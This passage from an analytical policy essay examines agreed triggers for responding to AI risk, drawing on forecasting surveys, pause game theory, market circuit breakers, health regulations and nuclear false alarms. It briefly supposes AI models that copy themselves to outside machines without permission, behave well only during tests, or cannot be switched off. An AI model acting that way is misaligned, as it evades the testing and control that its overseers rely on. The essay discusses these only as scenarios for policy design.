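| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 32.39% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These medians come from very small groups, so they are rough. For example, on a ten-minute version of the question about escalating deaths, the worriers' median after a yes was 37%, compared with 17% when they spent about an hour on it.

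Still, the table gives little reason to hope that an event will bring the two sides together. The finding about self-copying would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten, but only to 1%. If testers found nothing, the worriers would lower theirs by about two points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the answer should close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. For that pair, a yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the worrier would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. Mathematical milestones did even less, which suggests that the olympiad result would have been a poor trigger anyway.

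Apart from one question that ran to 2070, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the worriers it was whether safety researchers would. Each side was looking to its own kind of expert, a bit like the students in the smoke-filled room who glanced at each other to find out whether there was a fire.

An alarm that depended on everybody drawing the same conclusion from it would probably fail with people like these, but the premise requires only that the two sides agree on a response. One of the sceptics gave some support for this by arguing that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

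The study doesn't show that the two sides would have agreed on a response, because nobody asked them to negotiate one, and some of their comments suggest they might not have. A few worriers would be reassured if testers caught a model with these abilities, since it would mean that the tests worked. One sceptic thought that a model might qualify "only barely", and noted that the question did not require it to harm anyone. Sceptics may also agree too easily. If they put the chance of the event at 1%, they are promising a burdensome response that they don't expect to give, and they may dispute the wording if the event happens.

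People may interpret the same finding differently, which is a reason to agree on the response early. Suppose a developer has already promised to withdraw any model that METR finds able to copy itself, and to keep it off the market until METR has retested it. The parties then don't have to agree on what the finding means for 2100, as long as they have defined "able" in enough detail to settle borderline cases.

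### Rivals can stop together if they share a signal

Companies that agree on a response still have to worry about each other. Suppose that five laboratories are deciding whether to pause. If all five pause, each gains 10, because together they have avoided a danger. A laboratory that pauses while any of the others carries on loses 10, because it has given up business and the danger remains. A laboratory that carries on gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other four all pause, then pausing is worth

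10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which is positive only if *p* is more than one half.

That is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose the managers of one laboratory are 80% confident that each of the other four will pause, and treat the four decisions as independent. The chance that all four pause is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. Pausing then has an expected value of −1.8, so they carry on. At 95% confidence in each, the chance is about 0.81 and the expected value is 6.3. Pausing breaks even at about 84% confidence in each rival, or about 93% if there are ten laboratories instead of five.

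The managers also know that their rivals are making the same calculation. If each manager is 80% confident that each of the other laboratories will pause, they all decide to carry on, so the 80% estimate was much too high. All five laboratories can carry on even though each would prefer that all five pause.

A public trigger might raise the managers' confidence, because the other laboratories have made a promise and everyone will see who breaks it. It can also help even if no laboratory becomes more reliable. The figure of 0.41 comes from treating the four decisions as independent. If the laboratories have all agreed to respond to the same announcement, they will tend to pause together or carry on together, because the announcement in effect gives them common knowledge. If they always did the same thing, an 80% chance for each would also be an 80% chance for all four, and pausing would be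 worth 6 instead of −1.8.

The example optimistically assumes that no laboratory would rather carry on while the others pause. Suppose instead that a laboratory gains 15 if it carries on while the other four pause. Even a laboratory that is certain the others will pause now does better by carrying on, since 15 is more than the 10 it would gain by pausing with them, and no signal will change that. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. To get out of it, the laboratories would need a penalty for carrying on of more than 5 if each is certain the others will pause, or about 6 if it is 95% confident in each of them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two games AI companies are playing. A company in either game might announce that it would pause if its rivals did, because it loses nothing by saying so.

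A trigger is still useful in the harsher game, because nobody can impose a penalty without knowing who broke the agreement. An inspector can check whether a company stopped training within seven days of a notice much more easily than whether it exercised appropriate caution. The rivals also have to be able to see the trigger.

### Rules, standards and loopholes

Legal scholars have long debated the merits of precise rules and flexible standards. Louis Kaplow analyzed the choice in economic terms in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour on an expressway is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed there is a standard. Kaplow argues that they differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. Legislators do this beforehand when they write a rule, so a court only has to establish the facts. With a standard, the court does much of this work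 after the driver has acted. A rule therefore takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work to apply, both for courts and for drivers who want to know in advance how fast they may go.

Delay is a larger worry with AI than legal costs. A company whose model has done something alarming knows more about it than anyone else and has an incentive to argue that the company behaved reasonably. Under a standard of reasonableness, it may be able to argue this for years while the model stays on sale. If the rule is that the model comes off the market when it gains unauthorised access to an outside network, the company can only dispute whether that happened.

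On Kaplow's analysis, a rule is worth the effort of writing when the same sort of conduct comes up often, because one careful decision then serves for thousands of cases. But serious AI accidents are rare so far and don't resemble each other much, which on his reasoning points towards a standard. Rules can also encourage disputes about whether a case falls just outside them. The draft law that Anthropic promoted, with its figure of 50 people in danger, would give a company's lawyers a reason to argue that only 49 were, whereas a law against unreasonable risk has no such number to stay below.

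One answer is that even if accidents are rare, companies constantly decide whether to train, test or release a model, and a clear trigger helps with each decision. Another is that legislators can combine specific rules with a general one. Many countries do this in tax law, where specific provisions deal with known tricks and a general anti-avoidance clause covers schemes whose only purpose is to get round them. An AI agreement could oblige a company to act after a listed event and also let a regulator demand the same action after something comparably serious. This would restore some of the discretion, and some of the arguing, that the rule removed. The premise still holds in a more modest form, which is that a rule is harder to evade quickly. This matters most when the response is urgent.

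### Pausing now or pausing on a condition

The choice between general caution and a named event is sharpest in the debate about pausing AI development. An unconditional pause starts now. For instance, a government might ban any model that takes more computing power to train than the best current ones, and lower the limit as better methods reduce the computing power needed to build dangerous systems. A conditional pause starts when standard tests show that a model has passed a risk threshold, with a margin for error. The threshold might be that a model can do 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other machines, with 80% reliability. Development resumes once the developer has given good enough evidence that the danger will not arise.

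Supporters of a conditional pause think it would gain more time for useful work. AI safety researchers would have more powerful models to study before the stop. Governments would also have clearer evidence of danger by then, so they might keep the pause going longer. The condition should attract more support as well, because few people object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and nobody has to give up something they are already doing. Supporters also worry that an early pause would create an overhang, a stock of chips and ideas that builds up during the stop and makes progress faster afterwards. They also worry that if only some countries or companies obeyed, the less careful ones would catch up.

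An unconditional pause is simpler than a conditional one. Campaigners can explain it in a few words, companies have fewer details to game, and there is no risk that tests will miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous. With a conditional pause, a model could also pass the threshold before governments had agreed on a response. Governments can take a decade or more to negotiate a climate treaty, and even a narrow arms-control agreement between two countries takes years. So a conditional pause doesn't let anyone put off negotiating, although it may sound as if it does.

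In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worriers' median estimate of catastrophe was 9% if countries enforced a pause of at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants were imagining the whole world in which a pause occurred, and a world whose governments had managed to enforce one would probably be more careful in other ways, so the difference isn't an estimate of what a pause would do by itself. The worriers gave such a pause a 5% chance of happening, and the sceptics gave it 3%.

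The case for a conditional pause depends largely on how well the tests work. If testers can reliably spot a dangerous ability with some time to spare, a conditional pause provides most of the safety of stopping earlier with much less disruption. But if they can miss such an ability, the condition for pausing may never be met, and the case for stopping earlier is much stronger.

### Harm first, action later

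Many people's first complaint about triggers is that they excuse inaction, because a company can claim to be keeping the agreement as long as it stays below the threshold. The view of the sceptic who wanted the same policy at 1% as at 25% also supports this complaint, since if the risk is already too high, there is no obvious reason to wait. Yudkowsky's essay was largely an attack on people who were waiting for a signal before they started work.

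A building with a fire alarm still needs sprinklers and a stairwell free of petrol, and the fire code applies whether or not the alarm has rung. An AI agreement could similarly add a duty when a trigger occurs and leave all existing duties in force. Its signatories could choose triggers that come before any injury, such as a near miss or a bad test result. There is still a real danger that companies under commercial pressure will treat the trigger as the only limit that matters, and legislators may think they have dealt with the subject. It would help if the agreement stated that staying below the trigger does not excuse a company from its other duties.

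Some disasters, however, may come without a smaller event beforehand, which is why Karnofsky wanted tests, not incidents, to be the signal for biological weapons. The worriers in the forecasting study put only a 5% chance on two escalating, deadly AI incidents by 2030. Combined with their estimates in the table, this implies that roughly 96% of the catastrophe risk they saw lay in futures where no such pair of incidents had happened by then. That figure is rough because it multiplies medians from different people, and it doesn't count the many warnings that could come between 2030 and 2100. If the estimates are about right, a trigger that depended on mounting deaths would have done nothing by 2030 in nearly all of the futures that ended in catastrophe.

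An event can also happen without the right people noticing. H. G. Wells knew a lot about attempts to fly, but when he wrote a novel about flying machines in 1907, he didn't know that the Wright brothers had succeeded four years earlier. There had been occasional reports but few credible witnesses, and most authorities doubted the reports. The 2021 list of alarms describes a similar situation with AI, in which systems overtake people in one field after another at a pace that is hard to measure, and nobody can agree on whether to be alarmed. An AI system that behaved well only during tests would be a worse case, because the testers would have looked and found nothing.

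Some AI accidents may come without warning, and no choice of trigger removes this problem. It strengthens the case for triggers based on capabilities and for precautions that don't depend on any event. But many AI accidents probably will give some warning, so triggers based on events are still useful.

### Resilience instead of triggers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would put the effort elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think it may transform society but will remain a tool that people can and should control. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and firms to adopt those products are separate stages, each with its own limits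 on how fast it can move. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually understood.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and rely on resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, as their overall approach to catastrophic risks. Against AI-assisted hacking, that might mean repairing software faster and making sure hospitals can run for a week without their computers. Such measures are useful whoever or whatever causes the harm, and nobody has to predict the event. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because its harms would then be more like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

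They have a good point about cost. A hospital that can work without computers is better off even if AI never attacks it, whereas the main benefit of a trigger comes only if the event happens. But backup systems cost money every year, while a promise to pause costs little until somebody has to keep it. The two don't compete much for the same budget, and a government could pay for both.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about drastic measures applies much more strongly to an unconditional pause than to a conditional one. If AI stays normal, a well-chosen trigger will rarely go off. A false alarm is still possible and would do the kind of harm they fear, so their objection does count against sensitive triggers with severe responses. It is a weak objection to a modest response, such as an independent investigation, which would also reduce uncertainty.

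The main question is whether people can recover from the first serious failure. Resilience works when harm comes in amounts that a society can absorb and learn from, as it mostly has with electricity and the internet. It offers much less against an engineered epidemic or an AI system that people can no longer switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to attach probabilities to it. Someone could agree with them about the median outcome and still want an agreed response for the unlikely cases. They have also tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and a failed prediction would be a reasonable trigger.

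## How agreed triggers have worked outside AI

American stock exchanges have had agreed rules for when to halt trading since 1988, and governments have had rules about which diseases they must report for even longer. In other cases, such as the Chernobyl accident and the hole in the ozone layer, governments had to work out a response after the alarm. Comparing the two groups gives only a rough idea of what agreeing on a trigger in advance adds, because they differ in so many other ways.

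### Stopping the stock market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges had no joint plan for such a fall, and parts of the market stopped working. A presidential task force concluded that these breakdowns had acted as accidental circuit breakers, and that designing coordinated halts in advance would be far better. The exchanges adopted the first such halts a year later.

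The current rule measures how far the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. If the index falls 7%, all trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two levels apply only before 3:25 p.m. A computer checks the index every second, so nobody has to decide whether investors are panicking or have good reason to sell.

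The exchanges took several attempts to arrive at these numbers, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Year | Index | Falls that stopped trading |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% |

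The original mistake was to set the limits in points rather than percentages. As the Dow rose, a fall of 250 points became a smaller percentage drop, and by January 1997 it was less than 4%. The exchanges raised the limits, but the Dow kept rising. On 27 October 1997 it fell 350 points, which was only 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. When the market reopened, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and the exchanges had to close for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator, found little sign that the market had been short of buyers, and concluded that the limits were much too low.

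The exchanges switched to percentage triggers and set them high. These didn't stop trading in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, because the first trigger was a 10% fall. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because that trigger didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the crash began at 2:32. So the exchanges revised the triggers again, lowering them and extending the hours in which they applied.

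Rules about AI can become outdated in the same way as the 250-point limit. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will exceed that threshold unless somebody raises it.

The 2012 rule was first used in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 set it off four times in ten days. On 9 and 12 March the S&P 500 reached the 7% limit within six minutes of the market opening. On 16 March it took one second, and most companies in the index hadn't started trading. The fourth halt came at lunchtime on 18 March. Each time, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading for 15 minutes, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

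The exchanges had practised halting trading in rehearsals, which they hold four times a year. Each exchange must take part in at least two a year. On all four days in March, the New York Stock Exchange also had the other exchanges and the regulators on a conference call before the index had fallen 7%. Only the Chicago exchange that trades futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date, was slow to stop. Its staff halted trading manually about a minute after each halt began, and in that time investors traded some 4,400 contracts.

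It is less clear that the halts did any good. The Working Group concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, because prices became steadier after trading resumed. But its members came from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities, so they were evaluating their own work. A press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports a similar conclusion, but it comes from the exchanges' trade group, the World Federation of Exchanges. Nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without the halts. The index fell further after the halt on each day, though on 18 March it recovered to finish only 5.2% down.

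Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is more doubtful that the halts were needed. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that he saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as the index neared the limit, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts. So March 2020 is good evidence that people will carry out an agreed response when it is triggered, even in a panic, but weaker evidence that the response was useful.

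### China's four days

China's stock market circuit breaker failed quickly. It took effect at the start of January 2016, after a year in which share prices had soared and crashed. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of the largest companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. A 5% move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. and 7% by 1:33. On Thursday it reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second within about two minutes of reopening. Trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it had begun. The regulator suspended the rule that night. It said the circuit breaker hadn't been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, and it blamed a "magnet effect", according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. Investors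 who saw the index nearing a limit had hurried to sell before trading stopped, pushing it closer to the limit.

The theory behind the magnet effect is quite convincing. A halt leaves investors holding shares they can't sell, whatever news arrives. Some will therefore sell early, at a worse price than they would otherwise accept, and more will do so as the limit gets closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which this happens. It also finds that, between 2013 and 2020, American futures prices became more volatile at an accelerating rate as the market approached its limit.

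The Working Group, in contrast, found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. The two findings are compatible, since prices can become more volatile near a limit without reaching it. But two such days can't rule out an occasional magnet effect, and the group acknowledged that it had no data about the 20% level, where the fear of a halt should be greatest.

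In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied second-by-second futures prices from the four days when China's circuit breakers were in force. As the index neared a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but ordinary volatility and the probability of a further fall in price did not rise. More people wanted to trade immediately near the limit, but the supply of offers to trade with them did not increase. In an earlier period without circuit breakers, the index also moved far enough to have caused a halt, but jumps did not become more likely as it neared the would-be limit.

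This is probably the best evidence that the magnet effect existed in China, but it comes from only four trading days. Jian and colleagues say that there was no major economic news in that period, which seems inconsistent with what Shine reported at the time. The yuan had fallen to a five-year low on the Thursday, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire the next day. Investors therefore had reasons to sell quickly that were unrelated to the circuit breaker.

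Another study of Chinese prices in 2015 found no tendency for the index to carry on from 5% to 7%. There was no circuit breaker that year, so investors had no halt to fear and the study couldn't have detected a magnet effect. It did find 33 separate spells in 2015 when the index was at least 5% above or below the previous close. By comparison, the S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the Chinese limits were too low and too close together, and Chen also recommends wider limits where prices normally move more.

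AI triggers could have a magnet effect. If a company knows that one more bad test result will oblige it to stop releasing models, it has a reason to release its next model before running the test. Customers who expect a model to be withdrawn may rush to finish work with it, and if its weights are public they may make copies. Keeping the threshold secret would prevent the rush, but then rivals couldn't use it as a common signal. It seems better to set the trigger well away from ordinary events and to begin with a mild response, because people gain less by acting before a mild response begins.

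### When one case is enough

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries and cover disease outbreaks that may cross borders. Governments adopted the current version in 2005, after the respiratory disease SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries. A government must assess unusual health events on its territory and report qualifying events to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

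WHO requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype, whatever the circumstances. The reason is clearest for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, so even one case would mean an accident or an attack. A new influenza subtype might infect one person and spread no further, but health officials who waited for a hundred cases would probably be too late to contain it.

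For other diseases, officials must report an event if they judge that it meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. In Kaplow's terms, the regulations combine a precise rule for known dangers with a flexible standard for everything else.

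Covid-19 came under the standard because a new virus can't already be on a list. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, when its office in China noticed a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website, and then had to ask the Chinese government for confirmation. A government that reports an outbreak early risks losing tourists and trade, and a standard that requires judgment gives it room to delay.

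The decision to declare a wider emergency also depended on judgment. WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The definition requires an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response, but it sets no threshold for cases or deaths. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split, so the director-general waited. It met again on 30 January, and he declared the emergency that day, when there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, around 80 of them outside China.

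The week's delay matters less than the response to the declaration. It was WHO's highest-level alert, but it obliged governments to do very little because the accompanying recommendations aren't binding. The committee advised against restricting travel, and many governments restricted it anyway. Few used February to prepare hospitals or testing. Investors weren't alarmed either, as the S&P 500 moved by an average of only 0.7% a day in the first three weeks of that month.

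On 11 March the director-general called Covid-19 a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force under the regulations. That evening President Trump announced a ban on travel from most of Europe, and the next morning share prices fell so far that trading was halted. The word wasn't the only cause of the fall, but people seem to have reacted more to this familiar word than to the formal alarm, which few of them had heard of and which came with no instructions for them.

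Governments have since amended the regulations, and the changes, which took effect in September 2025, let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the conditions include a virus that threatens to spread across borders and health systems that may be unable to cope. These conditions are closer to a trigger than the old definition, but WHO still has to judge whether they are met, and governments are encouraged but not forced to act.

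Changes to the International Health Regulations bind every member country that doesn't reject them by a deadline. This makes a trigger much easier to update than under an ordinary treaty, where changes take effect only after enough countries ratify them. A country determined to stay out can still do so. Burci (2026) notes in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)* that the United States had started the process that led to the amendments. By the time they took effect, it had formally rejected them. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, reports that a few other governments did the same, mostly to protect their sovereignty.

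### Alarms without a plan

When reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, no treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident. Two days later, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected abnormal radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, and gave a full account in late August at a meeting in Vienna.

In September, only five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The first requires a country to immediately notify any other country that could be affected by radioactive material from an accident on its territory. The second sets out how countries ask for and offer help. The explosion, an unplanned alarm, had led governments to agree on a trigger for future accidents, although the country that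 has the accident still decides whether it is serious enough to report.

The speed depended on earlier work. In the two years before Chernobyl, the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and giving assistance. It also had lawyers who could draft treaties, and both Cold War blocs were already members. Some of the agency's work dated back to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. That accident released very little radiation and led to no treaty, but in response American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied it.

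Governments had a framework for protecting the ozone layer before the alarm came. In 1974, two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs but committed them to joint research and gave them a procedure for adding limits later. That May, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

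Governments used the procedure they had agreed in 1985 to adopt the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol initially aimed to halve the use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, and it allowed a large majority of members to tighten the cuts for everyone without a new treaty. They tightened them repeatedly, and countries have now phased out about 98% of the chemicals concerned. This wasn't a fire alarm, because nobody had agreed in 1985 that an ozone hole over Antarctica would oblige them to act, but governments had already settled where they would meet and what kind of rule they would write.

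Covid-19 is the discouraging case. It killed somewhere between 15 and 35 million people, so nobody could call the danger distant or theoretical. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in 2025. It has no real means of enforcement, the United States is not taking part, and governments left the details of sharing dangerous viruses and the resulting vaccines for later. They have also done surprisingly little practical work to limit the next pandemic, such as stockpiling good masks or cleaning the air in public buildings. Experts had also called for better preparation after SARS and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, with mixed results.

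### What four cases can show

Researchers interested in AI have compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19 to find out when a warning leads to an international agreement. They conclude that an agreement is more likely when a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a workable solution is ready. They doubt that an AI disaster would meet most of these conditions, and recommend building institutions now instead of counting on a crisis.

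The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the five conditions is thin. Five conditions, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four. The researchers also chose the cases partly because people who discuss AI often cite them, and knew how each had turned out when they looked for the causes. They acknowledge that the conditions overlap and describe the result as a rough map rather than a means of prediction.

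Some details fit the conditions badly. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the cause of the ozone hole was not yet clear, and scientists announced the results of the decisive expedition two weeks later. The solution was not quite ready either, since DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, did not promise to stop making them until 1988. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had an obvious cause, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and happened when the IAEA was well established, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan. This could be because Fukushima did less harm to other countries, or because the main treaties already existed, but with so few cases it is nearly always possible to find an explanation of this kind.

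The condition about governments' interests is also nearly circular, since governments that sign an agreement usually have some interest in doing so. A fairer test would take every nuclear accident above a certain severity, or every epidemic above a certain size, count how many led to agreements, and identify what those had in common.

An existing institution is probably the condition that deserves the most confidence, because it is clear how it worked. In 1986 the IAEA had a draft, a meeting room and the Soviet delegation. WHO had the equivalents during Covid-19, which shows that an institution isn't sufficient.

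### Two false alarms

Two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons show why it can be very dangerous to automate planned responses for the sake of speed.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, not the flames of rocket engines.

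On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. After several minutes it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Historians disagree about how dangerous the incident was, partly because Russia and the United States were on good terms and a surprise attack would have made little sense.

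In both cases, the instruments detected something that looked like the trigger. A rule requiring Soviet or Russian forces to launch on that signal alone could have started a nuclear war, and people's doubts prevented one.

Even a very accurate warning system will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm only once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, a typical thousand years will include one true alarm and a hundred false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

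Serious AI accidents may also be rare compared with the events that resemble them, so most alarms could be false. This is tolerable if the response does little harm and is easy to reverse. If a market fall that halts trading turns out to be harmless, investors have lost about 15 minutes, roughly as long as office workers lose when burnt toast sets off a fire alarm. A developer could similarly preserve its records and suspend a model's access to the internet automatically, and leave more drastic steps to people. But even switching off a model might need a human decision if hospitals or power companies depended on it.

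### What AI harms lack

A stock market circuit breaker depends on an index that a company outside the exchanges calculates every second by a published method. Regulators could also check decades of past prices to see how often a 7% fall would have stopped trading. AI has no such index, and people don't agree on what to count. If one faulty model gives bad advice to a million users, that could be one incident or a million. Without a record of past incidents, nobody can tell how often a proposed trigger would go off.

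The cause of an AI incident is also harder to establish. A laboratory can confirm that a patient has smallpox, and investigators could trace the fallout over Sweden to a Soviet reactor. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, researchers who discussed it as a possible warning about AI couldn't say whether the attackers had used AI. Even when an AI system is plainly involved, its developer may blame the customer who set it up, and the customer may blame whoever typed the instructions.

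The most serious difference may be that AI incidents are harder to detect. Swedish instruments picked up radiation from Chernobyl without Moscow's cooperation. If a model misbehaves inside a company, the evidence is usually in that company's records, and outsiders learn about it only if the company tells them or the model damages somebody else's computers. So an AI trigger would need inspectors with access to those records, or victims who know what has happened to them and where to report it.

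The rule about single cases transfers to AI better than the other rules because it doesn't require counting cases or estimating how fast a harm is growing. This is why some people have proposed copying the health regulations for AI. Governments would need to list a few events serious enough to report the first time they happen, such as a model copying itself to outside machines without permission, and define each one as carefully as doctors define a case of polio. They would also need something like the four questions, because Covid-19 shows that the worst event may not be on the list.

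Rehearsals should transfer to AI almost unchanged. AI companies and regulators could practise a shutdown four times a year, as the exchanges do, and would probably find problems like the Chicago exchange's slow link before a real emergency.

AI companies can't easily copy the arrangement among stock exchanges. A market-wide halt stops trading on every exchange at the same time, so none loses business to a rival, and the SEC approves the rules that bind them. An AI company that suspends its model has no assurance that its competitors will do the same, especially those in other countries.

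## Cheating with chatbots in schools and universities

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, any student with a phone could get a passable essay in under a minute for free, and teachers expected many to hand one in. Cheating is a good candidate for an AI fire alarm because people foresaw the harm and it began almost immediately, but schools and universities hadn't decided what would trigger a response or what the response would be.

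Within a week or so of ChatGPT's release, the writer Stephen Marche announced in The Atlantic that the college essay was dead, and fears of cheating grew over the next few months, according to ABC 17 News. Some teachers were less worried. Devereaux (2023), a historian, reported on his blog *Collections* that he had already received essays written by ChatGPT but thought the disruption was smaller than people feared. When he asked it how two books on Roman strategy were related, it replied that they intersected in some ways, although one is an explicit rebuttal of the other. He limited his judgment to the version then available, and the models soon got much better.

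In January 2023 New York City's education department restricted ChatGPT on school networks and devices. Fox News quoted a spokesperson who cited the effect on learning and the safety and accuracy of the content, while Education Week (2023) attributed the decision to worries about cheating. Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked the site. New York's restriction was milder than a ban, since schools could request access, as they could for YouTube, and pupils could still use ChatGPT at home. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, changed course in a Chalkbeat article, regretting the "knee-jerk fear" behind the restriction and encouraging schools to explore the technology.

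New York had two of the four parts of an alarm, a response and an obvious judge (the department itself). The trigger was little more than the product's arrival, and officials set no date or condition for lifting the block. They also hadn't agreed on the block's purpose, so nobody could say in May whether it had worked.

### Use, permitted use and cheating

Whether a student has cheated with a chatbot depends partly on the rules of the course. The Tab's *Huge surge in AI misconduct cases recorded at Edinburgh University* (2026) summarises the university's guidance, which lets students use AI to brainstorm, check their grammar or get past writer's block. They may not present its output as their own work or use it to translate their work into English. Individual courses can set different rules, so a student can get into trouble for a use of AI that another lecturer recommends. In 404 Media's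 *Teachers Are Not OK*, Robert Gehl, a professor in Toronto, points out that a lecturer may forbid AI while the university's own Microsoft software offers to help draft the essay.

The share of students who use chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how many cheat. The most helpful series of surveys comes from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025, and *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) surveyed 1,041 a year earlier.

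| Survey | Had used AI for assessed work | Had put AI text straight into assessed work | Thought that acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 53% | 3% | 3% |
| 2025 | 88% | 8% | 6% |
| 2026 | 94% | 12% | 15% |

Most of the 94% had done fairly innocent things, such as asking AI to explain a concept (61%) or summarise an article (49%). Pasting in AI text is closer to cheating, but the 12% figure is not an exact measure of cheating, because some courses now allow or even require students to use AI, and because it leaves out students who edited the text first. A quarter of the sample had done that, which would break Edinburgh's rules unless they acknowledged it.

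The last column matters most for designing a trigger. The share of students who thought it acceptable to paste in AI text rose fivefold in two years. Standards seem to have drifted as they did after the billion-dollar investments in AI companies, although some students may have been describing looser rules. The exact increase is uncertain because HEPI changed its polling organisation after the first survey and its list of options each year.

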